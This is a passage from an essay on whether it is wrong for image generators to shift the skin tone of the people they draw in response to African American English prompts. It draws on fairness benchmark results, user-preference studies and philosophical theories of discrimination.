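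However, each mistake often does little harm. In a variation on the Cosmos Club story, Bolinger imagines a guest who walks over to Franklin to get a drink, knowing that all staff wear nameplates and that a missing one will reveal the error before anyone speaks. Bolinger considers this harmless. A user who gets an unsuitable picture can also delete it before anybody else sees it, although that takes effort and doesn't help if the user never notices the pattern.

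Bolinger also allows inferences from what she calls social signals: behaviour with a publicly known meaning that people can avoid without much difficulty. If Franklin had worn a staff uniform to a Halloween party for fun, he would have had little reason to complain when a guest handed him her coat check. AAE is not such a signal, because it has no agreed meaning of "draw someone with dark skin" and avoiding it takes effort that MAE speakers don't have to make. By this test, the words "a Black doctor" justify drawing someone with dark skin, but a missing "is" does not.

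Munton's warning applies when developers carry a correlation over from captions to prompts, because the correlation may hold for photographs that people posted of their friends but not for pictures that they ask a model to invent. Munton (2023), in *Lost in (Modal) Space*, adds that matching beliefs to the evidence can help us know the actual world but make it harder to learn how things could be. Matching past photographs isn't always a virtue in an image generator, since people often use one to picture things that don't exist yet.

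For an evidentialist, the main danger is that the model uses its evidence badly, for example by letting a dialect feature outweigh everything else in the prompt. Basu, Moss and Bolinger would want more than good use of evidence, but neither their arguments nor Gardiner's excuse a model that overstates a correlation.

### Tracking a correlation without exaggerating it

The most defensible form of this view is that a dialect shift is acceptable so far as it tracks real information without exaggerating it. A researcher could test this by calculating an odds ratio for both the captions and the images, dividing the odds of a darker-skinned person for the AAE prompt by the odds for its MAE partner. If the ratio is 3 in both, the model has kept the correlation at its original strength, but if it is 3 in the captions and 30 in the images, the model has exaggerated the correlation. This test can't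 show whether the model's default distribution is fair, because a model could have the right ratio and still show too few darker-skinned people for both prompts.

The test can be demanding. If the effect of "finna" in *DrawL* corresponds to a rise from 14% to 86% darker-skinned people, the odds ratio is about 38. That shift would be justified only if the odds of a caption using "finna" instead of "about to" were about 38 times as high for pictures of darker-skinned people as for pictures of lighter-skinned people. This could be true, since most AAE speakers are African American, but nobody appears to have measured how often the two phrases occur in captions for each group.

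There is also a technical reason to expect exaggeration. Stable Diffusion normally uses classifier-free guidance, a method that makes images follow the prompt more closely. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the encoded prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the system then pushes the result further in the direction of the prompt:

ε_guided = ε(xₜ, t, ∅) + w × [ε(xₜ, t, c) − ε(xₜ, t, ∅)]

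With w = 1, this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Stable Diffusion usually uses w = 7.5. If the two prompts differ only in what they imply about skin tone, which is the simplest case, guidance raises the odds ratio to roughly the power w. A true ratio of about 1.6 could then produce one of 38. These numbers are illustrative, because real images depend on much else and the sampling only approximates this rule. But a weak correlation in the captions could become a strong one in the pictures, even if the network had learned the captions' correlation perfectly. Repeating the *DrawL* experiment at several values of w would show how much of the shift comes from guidance.

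Stable Diffusion has exaggerated a real pattern before. When Bianchi and colleagues had it draw software developers, the share who were white was far higher than among real developers in the United States. That comparison doesn't show whether the exaggeration came from the model or its training pictures, and the same uncertainty would arise for dialect. If captions by people imitating AAE have strengthened the correlation in the data, a model could match its data exactly and still exaggerate the facts about AAE speakers. Researchers would therefore need to compare the images with both the captions and actual speakers of the dialect. Until they do, the claim that the model is "neither creating nor amplifying" a pattern is only a hypothesis about the *DrawL* shift and can't yet justify it.

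## The view that adapting to dialect can be desirable

An image generator that ignored dialect would treat every user alike, but the results might not suit them equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the people it draws by default have light skin. If a user with light skin asks for four pictures of "a person reading", at least one will almost certainly show someone with a similar skin tone. For a user with dark skin, the chance is about one in three (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). The second user can ask again and specify a skin tone, which the first user rarely has to do.

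*"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues, 2023) uses "invariance" for the standard that a system should behave identically for all social groups, and "adaptation" for the standard that its behaviour should vary between them. The basic argument for adaptation is that invariance isn't neutral, because it can mean giving everyone the default that suits the majority.

### Relatable images

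Williams and colleagues see the shift in images as a possible form of personalisation, since users may relate better to pictures of people who share their dialect and trust the system more. But a still picture cannot show how someone talks, so the model has to use appearance, such as darker skin, as a stand-in for dialect. The suggestion is also untested, because the experiment did not collect users' opinions of the images.

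Williams and colleagues also mention a possible technical benefit. If a model sorts its internal representations of people by dialect, developers might be able to use that structure to even out skin tones across groups. One possible method is PCA whitening, which finds the main directions in which data vary and rescales them so that none dominates. They did not try this, and they don't recommend using dialect itself to correct bias.

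The argument about the majority's default is stronger, but it doesn't show that dialect is the right cue for changing it. A Black user who writes in MAE would get the same pictures as before. Many AAE speakers might too, because people don't always use their own dialect with machines. Williams and colleagues cite research suggesting that older Black adults may switch varieties when they talk to voice assistants. A more varied default would help all of these users without requiring the system to infer anything about them.

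### When treating groups alike is a mistake

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating groups alike. A typical test changes the race or sex of someone in a question and counts any change in the answer as bias.

This can penalise correct answers. The US military draft applies to men but not women, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong. A shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate a hijab. Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness.

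They built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each, 16,000 in total. Each question has three possible answers: one group, another group, or no difference between them. In half of the questions the correct answer is a particular group, and in the other half it is that there is no difference. The letters below stand for the number of answers of each kind:

| | First group | Second group | No difference |
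|---|---|---|---|
| Groups differ (the first group is correct) | A | B | C |
| Groups don't differ | D | E | F |

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model gets right. CtxtAware (contextual awareness) measures whether the model differentiates only when it should. Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 where they don't. Its DiffAware is 0.6 and its CtxtAware is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. Random guessing gives about a third on both.

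The two scores need to be read together. A model that picked a group for every question, and always the correct one where groups differ, would have a perfect DiffAware of 1 but a CtxtAware of only 0.5. CtxtAware also leaves out B, so a model could pick the wrong group in 900 of the 1,000 questions where groups differ and still get a perfect CtxtAware, as long as it never picked a group where groups don't differ.

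### Descriptive, normative and correlation tests

Wang and colleagues divide fairness tests into three types. Descriptive tests use questions with factual answers, such as which group is overrepresented in an occupation. Normative tests use questions whose answers depend on values, such as whether an employer should try to recruit more people from a group. Correlation tests check for associations without specifying whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. One correlation test compares the jobs a model supplies after "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as".

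A dialect-shift test is a correlation test. If the images differ from those for the MAE version, that reveals an association, but it doesn't show that the association is an error. No skin tone is factually correct for the prompt "A person who finna break a house of legos", and the prompt doesn't state any value that the picture should serve. A researcher would have to choose a real population to compare the images with to make the test descriptive, or state what the pictures ought to achieve to make it normative.

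Wang and colleagues left correlation tests out of their benchmarks because they consider them too underspecified to measure difference awareness. They favour solutions that involve the user when underspecified requests come up in real use. For example, the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", and a translation system can offer both. An image generator could similarly return a varied set of people, whatever the user's dialect.

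### How models perform

In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten language models. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Models with better general knowledge tended to score higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

When Wang and colleagues used four different prompts to tell three of the larger models to be unbiased, DiffAware usually fell. In some cases, the prompt changed a model's correct answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation to an answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged differentiation raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware. Changing how much a model differentiates is therefore easier than getting it to differentiate at the right times.

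Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, ran samples of the same benchmarks on newer models, including GPT-5.5. They asked the questions in 22 formats, which differed in how they labelled the options and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. The table shows GPT-5.5's lowest and highest scores across those formats:

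| Topic | Type | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious populations | Descriptive | 0.20–0.30 | 0.22–0.37 |
| Representation in occupations | Descriptive | 0.85–0.90 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Lawful different treatment | Descriptive | 0.75–0.79 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Grounds for asylum | Descriptive | 0.46–0.68 | 0.54–0.78 |
| Harmful assumptions | Normative | 0.14–0.40 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Harmful phrases | Normative | 0.26–0.55 | 0.86–0.93 |
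| Affirmative action | Normative | 0.70–0.88 | 0.74–0.86 |
| Cultural appropriation | Normative | 0.47–0.61 | 0.95–0.99 |

GPT-5.5 sometimes treats groups differently. On harmful assumptions and cultural appropriation, it rarely picked a group when it shouldn't have, but it missed many real differences. On occupations, it found most real differences, but its CtxtAware score was close to what a model would get by picking a group every time.

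The ranges are a reason for caution, since relabelling the options or reordering the answer moved some DiffAware scores by almost 0.3. Tang and colleagues also report that, for a typical model and topic, the format explained about 90% of the variance in DiffAware. That percentage makes the format seem more important than it is, because they kept the model and the questions the same, which left chance differences between repeated runs as the only other source of variance. The ranges are a better measure of how much the format matters.

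In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that bias benchmarks often rank models differently. Three of these researchers also worked on the difference-awareness study. Models' accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias test, correlated more closely with their performance on reasoning tests than with their performance on other bias tests. The differences in ranking may mean that some tests are poor, or that "bias" covers several different things. Either way, a good score on one fairness test is weak evidence that a model is fair in other respects.

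Another objection to the normative benchmarks is that their answers depend on contested values. Someone who opposes affirmative action would consider a low score on the affirmative action benchmark good. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to choose the benchmarks that fit their purpose and values rather than average all eight. Half of the benchmarks are also explicitly about the United States.

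### Why models miss differences

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues think that models with low DiffAware can still tell when group differences matter. They think these models apply the easier rule of treating everyone the same instead of working out whether group membership matters and what follows from it.

To test this, they had the model first decide whether the situation called for equal or different treatment, then answer the question in light of that decision. This method gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of ten models and the four normative benchmarks. It often beat even a method that showed the model a pair of examples from the same benchmark.

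But the improvement is weak evidence that the models could distinguish the situations. Only half of the questions call for different treatment, yet Llama-3-8B classified at least 98.9% of them that way on every benchmark. DiffAware counts only the questions where groups differ, so a model can raise its score by picking groups more often in general. GPT-5.6 Luna made the opposite mistake on cultural appropriation, where it labeled just 10.6% of questions as involving a relevant difference. On two of the four benchmarks, the final answers were about equally good whether the researchers replaced the first-step decisions with correct ones or wrong ones.

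Zhang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of seven models. When the models answered normally, six of them had more active neurons associated with equal treatment than with difference in over 70% of situations. This fits their explanation, but it would also fit a model that defaults to "no difference" answers and can't identify when they are right.

The test also limited every answer to a single token, so models answering in one step could not reason first. A model that reasons before answering may already do something similar to the two-step method.

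This research gives only limited support for adapting to dialect. It shows that treating groups alike can be a mistake, but its questions name or openly describe the groups. A model could be excellent at deciding when group differences matter and still have no good reason to guess which group a user belongs to.

### What people expect when a message hints at identity

Lucy and colleagues studied this less explicit situation. They used reply suggestions, the short ready-made answers that email and messaging apps offer, and ran five case studies. In each, they changed one feature of a message that might be connected with someone's identity:

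| Feature | Example of the change | A point that participants raised |
|---|---|---|
| Names | "Kalen got promoted", or another name | A reply that guesses "him" may be wrong |
| Parental roles | Signed "Dad" or "Michael" | Most people wouldn't call their father "man" |
| Countries | "I am traveling home to Serbia", or another country | "Have a fun trip" doesn't suit a country at war |
| Dialect | "Don't bring nothing" or "Don't bring anything" | Dialect from an outsider may offend |
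| Style | "I reallly liked" or "I really liked" | A drawn-out "helllp" can signal urgency |

They first gave the messages to three systems, including two that messaging apps were using at the time. The replies varied in coherence, warmth, formality and length, and some contained guesses about the people involved. Sometimes a system gave no reply, as with most country names and with casual spellings such as "freeeezing". So these systems did not meet the standard of invariance, but many of the differences helped no one.

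The researchers then recruited 491 people in the United States to compare pairs of replies, and also asked them whether suggestions should never, sometimes or always adapt to the feature in question. Participants supported adapting to style more than adapting to names.

People who favoured adaptation said it would make replies more natural. They wanted replies to follow social norms, respect cultural differences, use relevant facts (such as the weather in a country) and match the tone of the message. Participants' choices support matching the tone, since they found informal replies unusable in 28.6% of cases when the message was less casual, but in only 9.5% when it was more casual. However, participants disagreed about social norms. Some thought people should be more formal with their father, and others thought they could be less formal with family.

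Those who favoured invariance often wanted standard grammar, which they considered safer, or thought adaptation was unnecessary. Some believed AI wasn't advanced enough to adapt well. Others worried about false assumptions, since a name doesn't establish someone's gender or upbringing. Even a correct guess could feel "creepy" if it relied on indirect information. The doubt about AI's ability is less persuasive now than in 2023, but more accurate guesses won't reassure people who don't want a system to guess at all.

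Participants' stated views also differed from their choices. Some said that names were more ambiguous about gender than words like "Mom" and "Dad", but participants preferred stereotypical pronouns about as often for "Michael" and "Jennifer" (41.1%) as for the parental words (43.9%). A survey of stated views is therefore an imperfect guide to how people would react to a real system.

### The results for dialect

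In that case study, people were more evenly divided on dialect, with similar shares saying that replies should "never" and "always" adapt to it. The researchers used messages based on the speech of Black AAE speakers, with features such as habitual "be" and the double negative, and paired each message with a mainstream version.

Only 69 people took part, and 14 of them said they spoke AAE. These 14 were 21.6% more likely than the others to favour adapting at least sometimes. That difference would disappear if about three of them had answered differently, so it is only weak evidence of what AAE speakers want. People also do not always want systems to respond to the way they write. In the case study on style, participants who used the informal features themselves were 26.8% less likely to say that replies should always adapt.

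Some of the support for invariance may come from prejudice against the dialect. In an early version of the study, some participants thought replies suited the mainstream message better because they considered the AAE message ungrammatical. The researchers redesigned the task to draw attention away from the message's wording, but this attitude could still have influenced the final answers, since some participants asked for "correct" English in their explanations.

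When participants wrote their own replies to the AAE messages, almost none used AAE. One exception was a person who did not speak AAE but changed "Ok, sounds good" to "No big, I gotta car". This may have been a friendly attempt to match the sender's style, but an AAE speaker could easily take it as mockery.

A survey of 104 Black Americans in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. Respondents wanted to decide for themselves when a language model should write in AAE. They tended to prefer mainstream English as the default in formal settings and were more interested in AAE in less formal ones.

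In another part of the study, 228 Black Americans judged AAE that language models had written. When the models had suitable instructions and examples, their text seemed to them about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech. The preference for choice may therefore remain even if models become very good at writing AAE.

An average preference can also hide disagreement. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) cites earlier research showing that AAE speakers vary a lot in how they see the connections between language, race and identity. The paper itself studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can train chatbots to give the ones people prefer. These models were biased against AAE and predicted people's preferences less accurately when the text was in AAE. Chatbots trained with them may therefore learn little about what different AAE speakers want.

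### From text to pictures

These studies of preferences concern text, specifically whether people want a system to understand AAE and whether they want it to write in AAE. Wanting either is different from wanting pictures matched to one's presumed race.

Wanting to be understood doesn't support a dialect shift, in which prompts that mean the same thing produce different pictures. An AAE speaker who types "whip" wants a picture of a car, just like an MAE speaker who types "car". The model has to adapt to the dialect to give both users the same result.

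The wish for choice, if anything, counts against changing the images automatically. If people who write in AAE aren't always asking for answers in AAE, they are even less clearly asking for images of people with darker skin when they never mentioned skin color. Whether a system may act on such a guess without asking the user is a separate question.

The preference for mainstream English in formal settings also can't be extended to images. People may prefer it at work because employers expect it, but there is no comparable reason for a picture of an office to show people with light skin. A developer who applied the same rule to images would get white professionals and Black party guests, which hardly anyone would defend.

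Researchers could test the idea of relatable images directly by asking AAE speakers to write prompts and then showing them three unlabelled sets of pictures, which would be the model's usual output for an MAE version of the prompt, a set of mostly darker-skinned people, and a set with a wide mix. If most participants chose the darker-skinned set, that would support the suggestion by Williams and colleagues, which currently lacks evidence. If they liked the mixed set just as much, a better default could give them what they wanted without using their dialect to decide whom to draw.

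## The view that the shift wrongs dialect speakers

Williams and colleagues argue that the difference between the images generated from an AAE prompt and its MAE equivalent can do harm even if each is a good picture of a doctor. In their view, a generator that shows darker-skinned people mainly in response to AAE behaves as if Black doctors were unnecessary "unless a black person asks".

The doctor is only an illustration. The paper reports no separate results for doctors, and it measures skin tone, not race. The line also treats AAE speakers as Black and leaves out Black users who write in MAE.

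The line combines two complaints. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that the MAE prompt gives a dark-skinned doctor in 150 of 1,000 images and the AAE prompt in 400. One person might object that 150 is too few, and would still object if both prompts gave 150. Another might object to the gap of 250 because it ties a way of writing to a skin colour. A developer could close the gap by cutting the 400 to 150, but that would leave fewer dark-skinned doctors overall, so people who mainly want to see those doctors shouldn't welcome every change that makes the two prompts match.

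### Kinds of harm

Williams and colleagues classify the harms with a taxonomy from Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, who reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and found five broad types:

- representational harms, where a system reinforces beliefs that rank some social groups below others
- allocative harms, where it withholds opportunities or resources such as housing and loans
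- quality-of-service harms, where it works worse for some groups
- interpersonal harms, where it damages relations between people, for example by making stalking easier
- social system harms, where it affects society more widely, for example by deepening inequality

One case can involve several types. Williams and colleagues place the dialect shift under representational and quality-of-service harms.

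The finer divisions of representational harm come from Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*. They studied image tagging, in which software labels what a photograph shows, and identified four types. The last column of this table adapts each type to a generator that responds to dialect:

| Harm | Example from image tagging | Possible counterpart in a generator |
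|---|---|---|
| Erasing | Not tagging people in hijabs as "person" | Almost never showing a dark-skinned doctor for an MAE prompt |
| Stereotyping | Tagging female doctors as "nurse" | Showing a hospital cleaner when an AAE prompt asks for a doctor |
| Demeaning | Tagging a religious group's wedding clothes as "costume" | Drawing caricatures for AAE prompts |
| Reifying | Tagging gender as if looks could reveal it | Always pairing AAE with dark skin, as if the two were inseparable |

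The *DrawL* experiment bears on only some of these harms. It shows a link between dialect and skin tone, which could help to reify a group, but it doesn't show that AAE changed the jobs of the people pictured or produced caricatures. Williams and colleagues call the harmful effects "rare but present" but do not report how many images showed a stereotyped setting or role.

The definition of erasure needs some adjustment before it fits an image generator. For Katzman and colleagues, a tagger erases a group when it fails to correctly label the group's members or things tied to their identity. If it has no tag for a menorah, anyone can see the omission by looking at the photograph, but a generated image of a doctor has no original to check against. Shelby and colleagues therefore widen the definition to cover groups that are "systematically absent or under-represented". This works for generators,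 but it requires a view about how many of the doctors should be dark-skinned. Shelby and colleagues also describe erasure as the extreme end of under-representation, so 150 dark-skinned doctors in 1,000 might be too few without amounting to erasure, while five probably would amount to it.

Katzman and colleagues compare five ways to test image taggers for unfairness and find that each can be used for all four harms. One of the five is to change a single feature of the input, as Williams and colleagues did with grammar. This method alone therefore can't show which of the four harms, if any, a dialect shift causes.

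### Who might be harmed

The user is the most obvious candidate for being wronged by the shift. Shelby and colleagues quote a woman planning to marry her female partner who was sick of searching for lesbian weddings and seeing straight ones. A Black user who asks for "a doctor" in MAE and keeps getting white doctors may feel something similar. That user can add a skin tone to the prompt or switch to AAE, but an AAE speaker who wants the default mix has to switch to MAE. Williams and colleagues compare this to speech recognition, where one user reported, "I modify the way I talk to get a clear and concise response". The complaint is weaker for image generation, since some AAE speakers may like the shift and have no reason to change how they write.

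The people in the pictures are imaginary, so any harm to "those depicted" is harm to a group. Two overlapping groups are involved, dark-skinned people and AAE speakers. Default images that show few dark-skinned doctors affect dark-skinned people, including those who never use AAE. A strong link between AAE and dark skin misrepresents AAE speakers, including white ones. Someone who doesn't speak AAE but types a mock version of it as a joke may also get a picture of a Black person without asking for one.

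Later viewers see the pictures but usually not the prompts, so they can't tell that dialect had any effect. They may still notice a pattern, because people don't use AAE equally often for every subject. Some speakers keep it for people they are close to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of requests for doctors and 40% of requests for parties are in AAE, and that the share of dark-skinned people is 15% for MAE prompts and 40% for AAE prompts on both subjects:

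dark-skinned doctors = 0.95 × 15% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 16%

dark-skinned party guests = 0.60 × 15% + 0.40 × 40% = 25%

The generator responds to dialect the same way for both subjects, but viewers see more dark-skinned people at parties than in hospitals. A stereotype can therefore emerge from the whole collection of images even if no single prompt produces one. Nobody appears to have measured how often people write image prompts in AAE, or how this varies by subject.

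### How dialect can stand in for race

A generator isn't normally given the user's race, so the shift can count as racial discrimination only if dialect acts partly as a proxy for race.

People often treat a speaker's dialect as a sign of race, and the linguist John Baugh calls discrimination on this basis linguistic profiling. In a study he published with two colleagues in 1999, Baugh phoned landlords in the San Francisco area about advertised flats, using the same words each time but an African American English, Chicano English or Mainstream American English accent. In mostly white areas, the calls in the mainstream accent led to far more appointments. The landlords could not see him, so they were responding to his accent. A typed prompt has no accent, but it can still contain grammar and vocabulary that readers associate with a group.

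In *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) explain why such profiling can look respectable. Standard language ideology is the false belief that some varieties of a language are better than others, usually the ones high-status people speak. In the United States, they argue, the "standard" reflects the habits of middle-class white men. Someone who would never openly reject a tenant for being Black may still reject one for "bad English", and may even think it helpful to tell a person to speak "properly".

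Language models can reinforce this ranking. Smith and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT's replies had over 96% fewer AAE features than the messages it was answering, compared with a reduction of 22.1% for Standard American English. An image generator could make a similar distinction by depicting people it treats as ordinary when prompted in mainstream English and exceptions when prompted in AAE. This is probably the strongest reading of the complaint about the Black doctor, because the generator would be treating both the dialect and the skin colour as departures from the norm.

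Smith and colleagues also point out that avoiding one harm can cause another. Critics may see "figurative blackface" when a model writes in AAE for people outside the community, but if developers stop it from writing in AAE at all, AAE speakers can't fully use their own variety. Image generation raises the same problem, since a rule that stopped dialect from changing images might also block changes that AAE speakers want.

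The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson calls the corresponding difficulty in algorithms the proxy problem. Deleting race from a system's data doesn't prevent racial bias, because other features, such as a postcode, carry much of the same information. Developers often can't delete those features too, because the system needs them for its task. Dialect is one such feature, since a generator has to interpret "finna" correctly to depict the surgery as not yet started.

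Some dialect features are much closer proxies for race than others. In *DrawL*, "finna" shifted skin tone strongly, while "ain't" shifted it only slightly, towards lighter skin. So the claim that dialect stands in for race has to be tested separately for each feature.

### Whether the shift demeans anyone

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard accounts define discrimination as actions, practices or policies based on people's real or perceived membership of a socially important group, such as a race or religion. In this case, the practice is the developers' decision to release a generator with a dialect shift, or to leave the shift in place after learning of it. Philosophers disagree about what would make such a practice wrong.

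Hellman (2008) argues in *When is Discrimination Wrong?* that drawing distinctions among people is wrong when it demeans any of those affected. A law that sends Black passengers to the back of the bus distinguishes people by race, and so does approving a drug for Black patients with heart failure. If the law is wrong and the approval isn't, distinguishing people by race can't be enough to make an act wrong.

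In *Faces of Inequality*, Moreau describes Hellman's test as having two parts. An act must express the idea that someone is less worthy of respect, and have the power to put that person down. Spitting at one's boss expresses contempt but normally lacks this power. Moreau replies that the history between social groups can give such an act that power. If a white employee spits at a Black boss in front of white colleagues, the boss may keep the job but lose standing.

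A widely used generator probably has enough influence to meet Hellman's condition about power. The condition about expression is harder to meet because a picture of a dark-skinned surgeon isn't an insult, though the contrast between the two prompts' results may be. Someone who saw both sets of pictures could conclude that Black doctors are a special product for Black customers. An ordinary user sees only one set, but Hellman holds that an act can demean people who don't notice it, because its meaning depends on its social context and not on anyone's feelings.

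A change in skin tone alone is weak evidence that the shift demeans anyone. The case would be much stronger if an AAE prompt for a surgeon also produced a cleaner, or a surgeon in a dirty operating theatre. Researchers testing for demeaning changes therefore need to record roles, clothes and settings as well as skin tone.

### Whether it shows disrespect

Eidelson (2015) holds in *Discrimination and Disrespect* that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it shows disrespect for the personhood of those it disfavours. Personhood has two sides, equality and autonomy. Respecting someone's equality means, roughly, giving their interests the same weight as other people's.

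Eidelson focuses on autonomy in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, a later article on the US Supreme Court's "colorblind" approach to race. He argues that we treat people as individuals when we take account of the choices by which they have shaped their lives and remember that they can choose differently in future. We can do this without ignoring statistics about their group, and respect sometimes even requires attention to race. In a society with racial bias, two people with the same record may have overcome very different obstacles, so someone who ignores race may misjudge what each has achieved.

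On this view, guessing a user's group from dialect isn't disrespectful in itself, but it would be more worrying if the guess overrode what the user had chosen. If an AAE prompt asks for a surgeon with pale, freckled skin and the picture shows someone with dark skin, the system has given more weight to the user's supposed group than to the user's own words.

A generator has no attitudes, so any disrespect must come from its developers. If they never thought to test for the shift, they may have been careless. If they knew that dark-skinned doctors rarely appeared and ignored it, but would have fixed the same problem for white users, they gave some people's interests less weight. Disrespect could therefore be involved in one generator and not in another, even if their outputs were identical. We would learn more about this from the developers' meeting notes and bug reports than from more images.

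Eidelson also separates basic disrespect from disrespect that depends on convention. Raising a middle finger is rude only because people have given the gesture that meaning. He thinks *Powers v. Ohio*, a 1991 case about a prosecutor who removed Black people from a jury because of their race, mixes the two kinds. Justice Scalia saw no slight in the removal, reasoning that all groups tend to have particular sympathies. The majority saw one but never made clear whether the removal was insulting in itself or only because people would take it as an insult.

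Many people might be offended if they learned that a model had generated a picture of a Black doctor because they typed "finna." Their reaction would give developers a reason to avoid the shift, even if the guess behind it was innocent. But Eidelson warns that conventions about what counts as offensive can be too broad and get in the way of racial repair. A taboo on any attention to race could stop developers from correcting a default that shows too few dark-skinned doctors.

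### Whether it makes people worse off

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. To apply his test, we compare how people fare with the discrimination and how they would have fared without it, giving extra weight to those who are already badly off. This is simpler than a test that requires us to interpret a message or find out what a developer was thinking.

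Whether the shift leaves people worse off depends on what would replace it. With the invented numbers, developers could remove the shift by showing 150 dark-skinned doctors for both prompts. Black users who write in AAE would then see fewer doctors who look like them, and nobody would see more, so keeping the shift might do more good than harm. But developers could also remove it by showing 400 for both prompts. Users who write in MAE would then see more dark-skinned doctors, and AAE speakers would lose nothing. The shift may well leave people worse off than this second alternative would.

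Under a harm-based test, the shift can therefore be less bad than a skewed default applied to every dialect, yet both can still be wrong. Settling the question would require evidence about real people, such as whether AAE speakers dislike the pictures, whether they spend longer rewriting prompts, and whether the pictures change viewers' beliefs.

The test handles insults that make nobody worse off poorly. If a company mocked AAE speakers in a private file that no one ever read, the test would give little reason to object, though the mockery would still be wrong under an account that focuses on disrespect. This gap matters less for a public image generator, because whatever its images express is likely to reach someone.

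### Whether it keeps a group in a lower position

Moreau thinks discrimination can wrong people by unfairly subordinating them to others. It can also limit their deliberative freedom, roughly the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat a trait such as race as a drawback. Or it can deny them a basic good, something they need to be an equal in society and to be seen as one. Any one of these is enough to wrong someone, although other considerations may sometimes justify the practice.

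Her account of subordination has four typical features:

- The group has less power and authority than others in many parts of life, including less power to make others listen.
- People link the group with traits that attract less respect or more blame.
- Stereotypes make this treatment seem reasonable.
- Ordinary arrangements suit a dominant group and overlook the needs of the subordinate one.

Moreau uses the term "structural accommodations" for arrangements that suit some people and exclude others, even if nobody intends the exclusion. A step at a shop door, for example, keeps out people in wheelchairs. Once the step is there, a person who asks for a ramp seems to want special treatment, although the builder has already accommodated people who can walk.

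Moreau's best example for image generators is an art programme on Toronto's public transport. The transit commission hired artists to sketch passengers and hung copies inside its vehicles. Most riders belonged to visible minorities, but the sketches mainly showed white men. When Moreau wrote, they included only one woman, who was white. She phoned to ask why, and the director said that the artists were "just drawing" what they saw. In her view, leaving out the other passengers marked them as inferior, because it suggested that they were not normal enough to represent the typical rider.

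A default with few dark-skinned doctors resembles those sketches. It suits users who expect a white doctor and makes everyone else add a description. If writing in AAE then produces darker-skinned people, users get dark-skinned doctors only if they describe them or happen to write in AAE. On this account, the shift is a symptom of a problem in the default, and a generator that ignored dialect could have the same problem.

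A convenient default isn't always unjust, though. Moreau's example is shops that close at night, which is inconvenient for people on night shifts. If only judges and surgeons worked at night, the inconvenience wouldn't lower their standing. It is more troubling when the night workers are mostly immigrants in badly paid jobs, because it adds to their other disadvantages. By the same reasoning, a dialect shift would subordinate nobody in a society where AAE speakers had as much power and respect as anyone else. Whether the shift subordinates anyone therefore depends on the society as well as the images. In the present United States, where people have lost housing for "sounding Black", her four features seem to fit AAE speakers fairly well.

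The shift could also limit deliberative freedom. A nurse who writes in AAE and needs a picture for a hospital leaflet might have to wonder whether her grammar will change the patients' skin colour, a worry her MAE-speaking colleagues don't have. Her complaint would disappear if she could set the mix of people directly, whatever dialect she used. The argument from basic goods is harder to make, since few people need generated pictures in order to be equal citizens. It would be more plausible if schools or public services relied on a single generator and offered no alternative.

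Other philosophers question whether these are separate wrongs. Hellman (2020), in *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination*, doubts that the loss of freedom or of basic goods is independent of subordination. Sangiovanni, in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination*, argues that deliberative freedom isn't a separate reason to object to discrimination, and that Moreau's view is closer than she thinks to theories about what discrimination expresses. If they are right, what worries the nurse is a wrong of discrimination only to the extent that it helps keep AAE speakers in a lower position. Otherwise it is just an inconvenience, though developers may still have good reason to fix it.

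Moreau responds to theories about what discrimination expresses by arguing that it also has practical effects on people. A restaurant that makes waitresses wear high heels sends a message about women, but the shoes also slow the waitresses down. Likewise, an AAE speaker who has to rewrite every prompt loses time even if no one draws a conclusion from the pictures. This is a good reason to consider the user's extra work separately from the meaning of the images, because a developer might remove one and leave the other.

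### Whether imaginary people can be treated badly

A sceptic may say that nobody has been wronged, because the doctor doesn't exist. Pictures don't deny anyone a job or a flat.

This is right about the doctor, but the user is real and may have to do extra work. The argument also depends on every harm falling on a particular person. Katzman and colleagues define representational harms as harms to a group's standing, which affect all its members. The Toronto sketches fit this definition. Moreau objects to the whole set of sketches, even though no passenger had a right to appear in one and an artist who drew one white man did not wrong the woman in the next seat.

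The sceptic still has a point about the word "wrongs". Saying that someone has wronged each AAE speaker goes further than saying that a pattern is bad for them as a group, because it requires an agent who had a duty to act differently. Developers are the obvious candidates, but their responsibility depends on whether they knew about the pattern or should have looked for it, and whether they could have changed it with reasonable effort.

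### Whether one picture can matter

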